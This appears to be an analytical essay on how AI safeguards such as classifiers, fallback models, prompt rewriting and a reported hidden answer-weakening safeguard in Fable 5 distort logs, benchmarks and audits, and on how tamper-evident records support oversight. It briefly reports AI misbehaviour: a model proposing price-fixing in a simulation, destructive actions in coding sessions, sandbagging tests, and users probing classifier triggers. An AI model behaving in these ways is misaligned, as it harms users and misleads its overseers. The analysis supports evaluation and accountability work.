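Lakkaraju and colleagues described a related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a program that predicts well for them may predict badly for everyone else. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

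A classifier that blocks requests creates the same gap. If it blocks every request that scores above 0.8 for fraud, the operator can study what happened after the lower-scoring requests but never learns whether the blocked requests were fraudulent.

Recording missing outcomes as zeros can make this worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise. A recorded zero can therefore mean "no harm" or "no information". An analyst who reads every zero as "no harm" will conclude that the highest-scoring requests were the safest.

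The opposite mistake is to label every blocked request as harmful. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* warns of a similar error in models for Covid-19. A model trained to predict "death or intensive care" assigns a high risk both to dying patients and to patients whom doctors would have prioritised for intensive care. A classifier trained on its predecessor's blocks would likewise learn the predecessor's mistakes.

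### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Prediction models in obstetrics* about the threat that the "treatment paradox" poses to medical predictions. When doctors use a model to identify women with high-risk pregnancies and treat them, fewer of those women have complications, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The model also seems worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, because treatment lowers the high-risk group's risk and makes the two groups' results more similar, according to earlier research quoted on the web page *The treatment paradox*.

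Suppose a classifier flags 100 conversations in which users seem to be in crisis. Without help, 40 would end in harm, but the operator's response prevents 30 of those cases. The records show harm in only 10 of the 100 conversations, so a reviewer concludes that the classifier is right 10% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the response had prevented all 40 cases, every flag would look like a false alarm. The reviewer might then raise the threshold for flagging, and some users who needed help would come to harm because their conversations were no longer flagged.

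An operator with a useless system could misuse this argument by claiming that every flagged conversation that ended without harm proves the response worked. If 10 of 100 flagged conversations end in harm, the classifier may have been right about 40 of them and the response prevented harm in 30, or the classifier may have been right about only 10 and the response did nothing. Nobody can tell which is true from the outcomes of flagged conversations alone.

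*BRAIN-TIME*, a 2026 paper on addiction treatment, adds that evidence of benefit applies to the particular combination of model, threshold, workflow and response that researchers tested. An operator that replaces its classifier with an equally accurate one cannot assume that users will benefit as much.

### Altered answers as training and test data

Developers often reuse logs to train or test later models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how doctors' responses to a prediction can distort the outcomes that later hospital models learn from. A chatbot operator faces the same risk. If the travel company collects a year of Fable 5's answers to train a small model, Opus 4.8 will have written many of the answers about biology, and the company might blame Fable 5 for Opus's weaknesses.

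Training on corrected answers can be a good idea if the corrections are good, but it becomes a problem when nobody has marked which answers an intervention changed.

Selection can distort a test even if nobody has altered the text. In its June system card, Anthropic describes a test that measures how often a model invents a result when asked to use a tool it does not have. Anthropic built the test from 500 prompts on which Opus 4.6 had invented a result, which partly explains why Opus 4.6 scores lower than other models.

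A filter could bias a test in the same way. If a developer builds the test from failures that users saw, it will leave out the failures that the filter caught. A new model might then pass the test and still make those mistakes when the filter is off.

A similar bias arose in Anthropic's test of destructive behaviour. Anthropic found coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut each session off just before that point and had several models continue it. A model was more likely to act destructively when it continued one of its own sessions, because Anthropic had picked sessions where that model had gone wrong. To reduce this bias, Anthropic used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

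### Two models behind one score

The same system card contains a good example of how fallback can complicate a test result. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and Anthropic ran each task five times, for 445 trials. Anthropic reports these scores:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (the model without the new safeguards) | 88.0% |
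| Fable 5 (the same model with them) | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 (the fallback model) | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If those trials had gone as well as Opus 4.8's usually do, and the others as well as Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%

Its actual score is 2.6 points lower. If the trials without fallback averaged 88%, the fallback trials must have averaged

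(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) / 0.209 ≈ 70%

This is about 12 points below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scores by itself. Changing models halfway through a task may have caused the drop, but there are other explanations.

The tasks that trigger the safeguards may be harder than the rest, in which case the 70% estimate is wrong too. If the trials without fallback averaged 91%, the fallback trials averaged only about 59%.

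However, difficulty alone cannot explain the missing 2.6 points. If the flagged tasks were equally harder for both models, the prediction would still be 86.9%. Opus 4.8 would have to trail Mythos 5 by much more on the flagged tasks than it does overall. The overall gap is 5.3 points, and a gap of about 18 points on the flagged trials would account for Fable 5's score. A gap that large is possible, because if Opus 4.8 trailed only on the flagged trials, the gap there would be about 25 points and Fable 5 would be expected to score 82.7%.

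The switch itself may also have made the results worse, because Opus 4.8 has to continue work that another model began. Switching could occasionally help if the first model left a good start.

Chance is a third possible explanation. If all the trials were independent, the difference between the predicted and actual scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Chance would then produce a gap of 2.6 points or more, in either direction, a little over a fifth of the time. This probably overstates the noise, because all three configurations attempted the same tasks, and a task that every model always solves adds no noise.

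The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but results for each task would help. Anthropic could check how Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did on the tasks that triggered fallback, giving more weight to tasks that triggered it more often. If Opus 4.8 did just as badly when it worked on those tasks alone from the start, the switch was probably not the cause. Some doubt would remain, because an attempt that is already going wrong may involve stranger commands and be more likely to trigger a classifier.

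Fable 5's score of 84.3% is still the best estimate of how the public product does on these tasks, and 88% is the best estimate for the model without its new safeguards.

The gaps were smaller on two other coding tests. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80%, while on SWE-bench Verified they scored 95.5% and 95%. Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. An average of Fable 5's published scores therefore omits a test on which the safeguards would have greatly affected the result.

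Recording fallbacks helps readers tell which model produced a behaviour. For example, when the firm Andon Labs tested Fable 5 in a simulated vending-machine business, the model proposed price-fixing to its competitors. Anthropic notes in the card that no part of the test triggered fallback, so this behaviour came from Fable 5 and not from Opus 4.8.

### Audits with and without safeguards

Anthropic also audited the behaviour of both configurations. In these audits, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations, and another scores the results.

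| | Without the new safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback |
| Investigations per model | About 2,900 | About 440 |
| Scenarios | Misuse, harmful actions on the model's own initiative, and ordinary use | Attempts at misuse |
| Investigator | Two models | One model, limited to 50 actions |
| Susceptibility to misuse | Comparable to Opus 4.8 | Lower than Opus 4.8 overall |

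The larger audit examines how the model tends to behave without outside intervention, which matters to the partners who use Mythos 5 and to anyone worried about stolen weights or requests that the classifiers miss. The smaller audit examines how well the public product resists misuse. Over half of the smaller audit's conversation transcripts included a fallback to Opus 4.8, so that model produced much of the evidence about Fable 5.

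At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they share the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable when no safeguard triggers, but weaker for conversations that Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the audit of Mythos 5 does not capture the effect of the safeguards.

To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to run the same 440 investigations on Mythos 5, with the same investigator and the same limit on session length. Subtracting one audit's scores from the other's would not measure it, because Anthropic changed the scenarios, investigators and session length along with the safeguards.

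### Saving the raw output and running in shadow mode

The simplest remedy is to save the raw output before changing it. This works well for filters that check a finished answer, because the original text already exists. It does not work for interventions that act earlier. If software rewrites the prompt, the model never answers the original prompt unless the operator runs it separately. If a classifier stops an answer halfway, only the first half exists. Storing raw outputs also creates a risk, because they can contain private information or dangerous instructions.

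Shadow mode works well for measuring how often an intervention would act, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers, but it cannot show how the conversation would have continued afterwards. If the system refuses a customer's question, she might rephrase it, give up or complain, but in shadow mode she gets an answer and has no refusal to react to.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) show in *Features as Rewards* how large these later effects can be. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. When probes on the model's activations flag a doubtful claim, the model decides in a separate conversation whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. The software can insert the result into the answer, so that the model continues from the corrected text. In a control condition, the software only saves the result, and the model continues from its original text.

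With inserted corrections, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. The researchers divide the reduction as follows:

- 10 points from the training, which made the model less likely to invent facts in the first place
- 13 points from corrections that fixed individual claims
- 35 points from the influence of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer

Most of the benefit therefore came from text that the model wrote after a correction. In the control condition, where the researchers counted the claims that the saved corrections would have fixed, the reduction was 31%. A developer who tested this system only in shadow mode would have considerably underestimated its benefit.

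Part of the benefit came with a drawback, because answers with inserted corrections contained fewer factual claims, averaging 59.1 compared with 63.6 from the original model. The trained model made 63.4 in the control condition, so the inserted corrections seem to have made it more cautious.

The inserted corrections also slightly reduced the share of false claims the probes caught, from 61% in the control condition to 56%. If an operator measures such a detector's miss rate in shadow mode, that rate might no longer be accurate once the detector is switched on.

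### Random holdouts

A random holdout is a randomised comparison in which the operator leaves only a small share of flagged requests alone and observes the outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on the same idea, in which decision-makers make some decisions in order to learn the true outcome. *From algorithms to action*, a paper on medical decisions, notes that randomised trials are expensive and usually too small to cover many kinds of patient.

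Rare harms make it hard to choose the size of the holdout. In the first section's example, a classifier flags 95 harmful and 9,999 harmless requests out of a million. A 1% holdout would contain about 101 flagged requests, with a 39% chance that none of them is harmful. A 10% holdout would contain about 1,009. If reviewers found ten harmful requests among them, they could estimate that 1% of flags are correct, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, but the system would already have answered all ten.

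Operators sometimes get a similar comparison without planning one. Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges. When cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, researchers can learn what happens to defendants whom stricter judges would have detained by looking at those whom lenient judges released. Similarly, an operator that introduces a stricter classifier on a random half of its servers could compare the two halves. Comparing customers who chose their own thresholds would be less reliable, because a bank and a games company receive different requests.

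### Reweighting

If a holdout is impossible, an analyst can try to correct the existing records by giving more weight to the kinds of request that interventions usually remove. With n requests, let Z_i be 1 if the outcome without intervention is known for request i, and let e_i be the probability of knowing it. The estimated average outcome without intervention is

(1/n) Σ_i Z_i Y_i / e_i

Suppose the travel company has 1,000 conversations about medicines, of which 200 mention alcohol. Staff interrupt half of those 200 and none of the others. Of the 100 uninterrupted alcohol conversations, 10 end in a dangerous answer, as do 8 of the 800 that don't mention alcohol. The raw rate among uninterrupted conversations is 18 out of 900, or 2%. Counting each uninterrupted alcohol conversation twice gives 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8%.

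*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* applies a more elaborate method to medical records. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know the patient's risk without it, but many patients in the records started treatment during the period they cover.

Reweighting depends on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* calls conditional missingness at random and strict overlap. The first requires that, among conversations that look the same in the records, the choice to intervene does not depend on how dangerous the answer would have been. If staff intervened whenever a customer sounded drunk on the phone, but the records do not mention it, the 2.8% estimate is too low.

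Every kind of conversation must also have some chance of running without interruption. An automatic threshold breaks this condition. If software blocks every request that scores above 0.8, there are no uninterrupted conversations above that score to give extra weight to. This is partly why reweighting suits live classifiers poorly. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

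If staff had stopped all 200 alcohol conversations, the analyst would know only that between 0 and 200 of them would have ended dangerously, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%.

Human judgement can replace some of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the outcome as known in cases where experts consistently agree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' opinions about what would have happened to cardiac arrest patients, for whom treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a recovery. An operator could likewise ask reviewers to read blocked requests. Their opinions would be better than no outcome data, but experts can agree and still be wrong.

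### Paired tests

A paired test runs the same tasks with the safeguards on and off, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose a tester runs 445 different tasks once in each configuration. Thirty succeed only without the safeguards, 13 succeed only with them, and the rest have the same result in both. The model therefore completes 17 fewer tasks with the safeguards on, a drop of 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 6.7. If the tester had used a separate set of 445 tasks for each configuration and got the same scores, the interval would have been about −0.7 to 8.4, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

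Paired tests avoid exposing real users to risk, and they suit developers, who can switch off their own safeguards. Outside testers usually need the developer's permission. The results apply only to the tasks tested and to the classifiers as they were at the time of the test. For example, a benchmark of coding tasks cannot show how a distressed person will respond to a helpline message.

### When withholding protection is wrong

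D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also harder. A holdout exposes some people to a risk so that the operator can better protect others later.

This can be acceptable if the harm is small and reversible and the operator doesn't know whether the intervention helps. Few people would object if a travel company let through one in twenty jokes that its filter flagged as rude, to find out how often the filter is wrong. Leaving a suicidal user without a protection that probably works is different, because the harm may be permanent and a person in crisis is poorly placed to consent to an experiment. Letting through help with a weapon is worse still, because the likely victims never used the system.

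The operator can still learn something in these cases by generating answers without delivering them. It could refuse a random sample of flagged weapons requests as usual, run copies of them through the model on a closed system, and have cleared experts grade the answers before deleting them. This would show how often the classifier blocks harmless science, but not how much harm the blocking prevents.

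For less dangerous subjects, the operator could also limit a holdout to scores just above the threshold, where a released request is least likely to be harmful. The operator would learn whether to move the threshold slightly, but nothing about the highest scores.

Refusing to run any such test also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. If a classifier wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher, the log records a successful block but not the work she lost. An operator that rules out a live holdout for safety reasons therefore has even more reason to check its blocks on a closed system.

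## Interventions that users cannot see

When a classifier blocks a researcher's request, she loses some work, but she usually knows it was blocked and can look for help elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with one safeguard designed to operate without the user's knowledge.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic described the safeguard in the 319-page system card it published with Fable 5 on June 9, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three methods for doing this, which were changing the prompt, steering the activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning,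 which trains a small set of weights that software could switch on for selected requests. Anthropic would not switch the request to another model or notify the user.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to the same passage, reproduced by thezvi, the company expected the model to behave almost normally otherwise and to "still respond helpfully".

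The effect on a few customers was much larger than the average. If all the altered requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered 30% of their requests. If they together sent 1% of all traffic, it would have altered 3%.

Anthropic has given two reasons for the restriction. In the revised system card, it says it worries about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe that risk is. A spokesperson also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

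Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in "an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Telling users about the safeguard addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's objection.

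On June 10, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front. The revision describes the fallback instead of the hidden safeguard, but keeps an account of how the earlier safeguard had affected the model. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress, but the "version of these safeguards we launched" did not increase that distress compared with the unmodified model. The word "launched" suggests that Anthropic used the hidden safeguard on real requests, although The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes it as a plan. Anthropic's public statement did not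 identify the answers the company had already weakened, so a customer who had asked about training software on launch day could not tell from the statement whether to ask again.

### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic explained its original choice in a post that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

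- Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it.
- A safeguard that users can probe has to be more robust, which in practice means broader.
- A broader safeguard affects more legitimate requests.
- A hidden safeguard can therefore be narrower and leave more legitimate users alone.

Anthropic added that robustness takes time, so hiding the safeguard also let it release the model sooner.

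The premise about probing is correct, but concealment only slows it. When the fallback is visible, a user needs just one request to learn whether that request triggers the classifier. When it is hidden, she has to judge from the quality of the answers. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves a certain kind of problem 80% of the time, and the weakened version 50%. A user who knows both rates would need about 25 attempts to tell which version she has, with a 5% risk of error either way, and a user who doesn't know them would need more.

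It is unclear how long the rule would have stayed hidden, because Anthropic disclosed it before anyone discovered it. OpenAI's users noticed two cases of rerouting, but they had technical data that pointed to a different model. Fable 5's hidden safeguard did not change the model, so checking the model's name would not have exposed it. Poor answers might still have revealed it, and the reasoning failures in the early prototypes would have been hard to miss.

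Anthropic also faced a dilemma about how much to weaken the answers, because a frontier developer can probably measure any weakening large enough to slow it down, and a weakening too small to measure probably doesn't slow anyone much. Such a developer has its own tests and can put the same questions to other companies' models. A graduate student has far fewer ways to check, so the weakening would probably stay hidden longest from people the safeguard was not meant for.

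An important exception is a subtle mistake in training code, which may do damage weeks before anyone traces it, even at a well-equipped laboratory. But a legitimate researcher whose request the classifier flagged by mistake would face the same delay.

The claim that robust safeguards must be broad is only partly right. Anthropic wants a safety margin around its cybersecurity classifiers partly to defend against people who probe for gaps, which supports the claim. But it also wants the margin because classifiers miss some harmful requests by accident, and hidden classifiers make accidental mistakes too.

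A better classifier can be both narrower and more robust, as the latest version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers seems to be. Developers with less time can partly compensate by making a classifier broader, which fits Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

Anthropic's other choices weaken the argument further. It told users from the start about fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where successful probing could help someone plan an attack. If it accepted that risk, it is hard to see why help with chip design needed more secrecy. Anthropic could reply that it accepted a very broad classifier for biology, and that an equally broad one for AI development would have driven away many programmers. That commercial concern is a reasonable basis for delaying the safeguard or the model, but not necessarily for hiding what the safeguard does.

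It is also unclear how much Anthropic broadened the classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic still describes them as narrowly targeted and gives no new traffic estimate to replace the 0.03%.

The number of mistakes is a poor measure of a safeguard's harm, although a broader safeguard affects more legitimate requests. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, use another product or complain, but one who gets a weakened answer without a notice may act on it. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had trouble checking its claim of "very few false positives".

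Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 300 requests in a million and a visible one wrongly affects 3,000. The hidden safeguard does less direct harm in total only if its average mistake is less than ten times as harmful as the visible one's. Losing a week to bad advice from a hidden intervention is far more than ten times as harmful as losing a minute to a visible notice.

### What hidden weakening does to everyone else

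The remaining cost falls on people whose answers nobody changed. Take the same success rates, so that Fable 5 fails on 20% of problems normally and on 50% when weakened. An average user, with a 0.03% chance that the safeguard applies, sees a bad answer. The chance that the safeguard was active is then

0.0003 × 0.5 / (0.0003 × 0.5 + 0.9997 × 0.2) ≈ 0.07%

She would be wrong to suspect interference. Now take someone at an organisation where the safeguard affects 30% of requests:

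0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 52%

After a bad answer, this user should think interference slightly more likely than not, but if she blames the safeguard every time, she will be wrong in almost half the cases. Neither user knows which group she is in, because Anthropic does not publish exactly what triggers the classifier. A programmer who trains small models for a hospital could reasonably worry about interference, even if the safeguard never affects her work.

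Benchmarks have a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers dealt with the visible fallback. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published two sets of scores, so readers can choose the one that suits their purpose. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

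Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, reports separate pass rates for the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself (22.8%) and those that Opus 4.8 took over (17.6%). Separating them took some work because Claude Code, the program used for the tests, recorded each switch in a separate log event and not in the answer.

If the weakening had been hidden, testers could not have separated normal answers from weakened ones, and would have published a single score that mixed the two in unknown proportions. Most benchmarks contain little frontier AI development, so most scores would have changed very little. FrontierSWE is closer to the restricted subject because its tasks include designing new methods for training models. A low score there could have meant either that the model was bad at AI research or that Anthropic had made it worse.

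Hidden interventions can affect safety evaluations as well as rankings. An outside evaluator who tests whether a model can automate AI research might underestimate the danger if a hidden safeguard is active. To the evaluator, the safeguard's effect would look much like sandbagging, which Anthropic's system card reports testing for and in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on tests of dangerous skills.

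Anthropic's list of risks from a misaligned model also includes the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. If an engineer at one of those developers had noticed that Fable 5 kept giving bad advice about training code, she could not have told whether the model had developed a dangerous tendency or was working as Anthropic intended. In Anthropic's original card, the section that lists this risk had a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguard. The company removed the footnote on June 11 as no longer relevant.

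### Did publishing the policy make it acceptable?

A defender of Anthropic can point out that it published the policy on launch day. Because the policy was public, customers who disliked it could use another model and critics could object to it. A company that had hidden the policy as well as the interventions might have avoided the protests. It would be bad if companies learned from this case to disclose less.

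But Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction in the model's documentation. Engadget and Quiroz-Gutierrez both described the restriction as a switch to a weaker model, which Anthropic had expressly ruled out in the card. If technology reporters misunderstood the policy, many customers probably did too.

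Even a customer who read the passage carefully would know only that Anthropic weakened some answers. She would not know whether it had weakened hers. An operator can keep four different things secret, and the arguments apply to each of them differently:

| What the operator may hide | Fable 5 at launch | After the change | How secrecy hinders probing | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
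| The rule: which subjects it restricts | Published | Published | People don't know there is anything to probe | The chance to choose another product |
| The trigger: exactly which requests set off the safeguard | Secret | Secret, though each notice reveals a little | Directly | Little, if she learns when it happens |
| The event: whether the safeguard changed this answer | Secret | Disclosed | Each test takes many requests instead of one | The ability to judge the answer |
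| The method: how the safeguard changes the answer | Published in outline | Published | It is harder to work around the change | Little, if she learns when it happens |

Concern about probing is a good reason to keep the trigger secret. Publishing a classifier's exact boundary would help attackers a great deal, and most users don't need to know it if they see a notice whenever they cross it. Much the same is true of the method's technical details.

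Hiding the rule is much harder to justify. It would hinder probing only until someone noticed the restriction, and until then customers would pay for help with work that the operator was secretly obstructing. Anthropic did not hide its rule, and its defenders are right to give it credit for that.

The main disagreement is over whether to tell users when an intervention happens. Anthropic's argument has some force here, because notices help people probe what triggers an intervention. But hiding interventions when they happen also causes nearly all the harm to honest users. Unlike publishing the rule, a notice lets the engineer get a second opinion, the tester report two scores, and everyone else stop worrying about answers that arrive without a notice.

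An operator could compromise by delaying the notice. If Anthropic told customers a month later which answers it had weakened, someone testing the classifier would wait a month for each result, but a researcher could still correct her paper. The notice would come too late for anyone who had already acted on a weakened answer, so delayed notice suits benchmark results better than urgent work.

### One request handled in three ways

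Suppose the travel company is training a small model to sort customers' emails. Training runs on eight machines and keeps stalling, so an engineer sends Fable 5 the code and logs and asks why. Training stalls because one machine has a slow disk and the other seven have to wait for it. An unmodified Fable 5 would find this problem, but a classifier mistakes the job for frontier AI development.

| | Silent degradation | Silent rerouting | Open refusal |
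|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer receives | A plausible suggestion to upgrade the network | Opus 4.8's best answer, under Fable 5's name | A notice that Fable 5 will not help, with the reason |
| What she probably does | Upgrades the network, then looks for another fault | Fixes the disk if Opus 4.8 finds it; otherwise concludes that Fable 5 can't | Asks a colleague or another model straight away |
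| What her records show | A bad answer from Fable 5 | An answer credited to the wrong model, unless technical data name the right one | A refusal |
| What a rival developer would learn from the same request | Very little | Very little, unless technical data name the model | That this request triggers the classifier |

Silent rerouting is less harmful than silent degradation in one respect, because the public can test Opus 4.8 directly to see how good its answers are. Only Anthropic could have deliberately run the weakened Fable 5, so outsiders had no comparable way to learn how bad its advice might be.

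Degradation has an advantage if it works as narrowly as Anthropic expected. If the engineer also asks for a summary of the logs for her manager, the weakened Fable 5 may write a better one than Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish a test of this, and failures in its early prototypes suggest that keeping the effect narrow was difficult.

The open refusal gives her the least help, but she loses only the time it takes to ask someone else. If she has nobody else to ask, a visible fallback is better, because she gets the answer from Opus 4.8 and knows where it came from. Its only disadvantage to Anthropic, compared with silent rerouting, is what the notice reveals to people probing the classifier. For a stalled email sorter, that matters less than keeping an engineer from replacing the wrong part.

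## Keeping a record that outsiders can check

An engineer who isn't told that her answer was weakened could still find out later if the operator recorded the change and let someone she trusts check the record. Many logs don't contain enough for that. In an article on audit trails, ISACA argues that a saved prompt and answer are only a transcript and don't show which documents the system retrieved, whether a safeguard ran, or whether anyone bypassed it.

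### What the record has to contain

The traveller from an earlier section asked about taking sleeping tablets with wine, and the software removed the wine from her question. This invented record contains enough to reconstruct what happened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; October 5, 2026, 09:41:07 UTC |
| Requester | Customer 7730, signed in |
| Original prompt | "Can I take two of these sleeping tablets with wine on the flight?" |
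| Check of the request | Medicines classifier, version 12: score 0.83, threshold 0.70, flagged |
| Action | Rewriter, version 4, replaced the question |
| Effective prompt | System prompt, version 31, then "Can I take these sleeping tablets on a flight?"; no retrieved documents or earlier messages |
| Model and settings | Supplier's model, September 14 version; temperature 1 |
| Raw output | "Yes, most people can." |
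| Check of the answer | Same classifier: score 0.35, threshold 0.70, not flagged; software added a standard warning |
| Delivered output | "Yes, most people can. Ask a doctor if you are unsure." |
| Human override | 09:52: K. Lind, a pharmacist authorised to correct medical answers, saw the flag and told the customer not to drink wine with the tablets |

An investigator with only the original question and the delivered answer would probably conclude that the model had ignored the wine. If she had only the effective prompt and the raw output, she would find nothing wrong. She can trace the mistake to the rewriter by comparing the two prompts. She also needs the score and the threshold, because with a threshold of 0.85 the question would have reached the model unchanged.

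The last row names a person and her authority because a general statement that staff supervise the system proves very little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point about organisational charts. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what triggers her involvement and whom she can call on.

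Version numbers help only if the company keeps what they refer to. If it deletes version 12 of the classifier, nobody can check whether the question scores 0.83. The supplier controls the model and may retire it, or apply classifiers or steering that the travel company can't observe. Unmitigated Risk points out that a customer in this position can at least keep what it sent and what it got back. The supplier would have to keep its own record under the same request number, including the direction and strength of any steering.

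### Hash chains and signed logs

The company could later change the score from 0.83 to 0.13 to make it look as if the classifier had missed the question. A hash chain can expose this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The software calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint together:

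h_n = H(h_{n−1}, r_n)

Here r_n is the nth record, h_n is its fingerprint and H is the hash function, often one called SHA-256.

In a toy version, each record is a two-digit score, and its fingerprint is the last two digits of three times the previous fingerprint plus the score. The chain starts from zero.

| Record | Original score | Fingerprint | Altered score | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
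| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 83 | 19 | 13 | 49 |
| 3 | 45 | 02 | 45 | 92 |

Changing the second score also changes the third fingerprint, from 02 to 92. In the toy version, a forger could restore it to 02 by raising the third score to 55. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

The company can still cheat by altering a record and recalculating every later fingerprint. The new chain would be consistent, so only someone who had kept the old fingerprint could detect the change. The company therefore has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside, such as a regulator. If it does so once a day, it can still rewrite up to a day's records. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends hash chains as a way to make tampering evident without a trusted third party, but that is too optimistic when the company keeping the records might tamper with them.

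The company digitally signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the company signed it. If a regulator later produces a signed fingerprint that doesn't match the log, the company can't plausibly claim that the regulator invented it.

Together, these tools can prove that a record has not changed since an outsider received its fingerprint, but not that the record was true or complete when it was written. The software could write 0.13 when the classifier returned 0.83, or write nothing at all, and the company would then chain and sign a false log. Giving each customer a receipt with her record's fingerprint would help reveal missing records, because she could later ask to see the entry. She could check her question and the delivered answer, but not the score.

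### Private questions and dangerous answers

The sample record contains a customer's identity and a question about her health. If she asks the company to delete it, removing the entry would break the chain. If the chain holds only each record's fingerprint and the text is stored elsewhere, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. Someone who suspected what she had asked could still hash the guess and compare fingerprints, so the software should mix a long random number into each record before hashing it, and delete that number with the text.

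After the deletion, the log proves that a record existed but not what was in it. That may be right for an ordinary customer, but a bereaved family may need the conversation as evidence. Operators therefore need a way to suspend deletion when someone reports serious harm.

If a classifier stops answers about biological weapons halfway through, a complete log of raw output would collect thousands of dangerous partial answers in one place, where someone might steal them. The operator could encrypt them so that opening one requires keys from two people. It could also have experts with security clearance grade each answer, then keep the grade and the fingerprint and delete the text. A later investigator would have to trust the grade, since nobody can recover a text from its fingerprint. I think losing the text is reasonable for weapons answers, but not for a disputed medical answer, which is much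 less dangerous to keep.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

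Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention effective prompts, classifier scores or raw outputs. A provider has to infer that it should log a rewriter's changes, because it could hardly identify the rewriter's risks without them.

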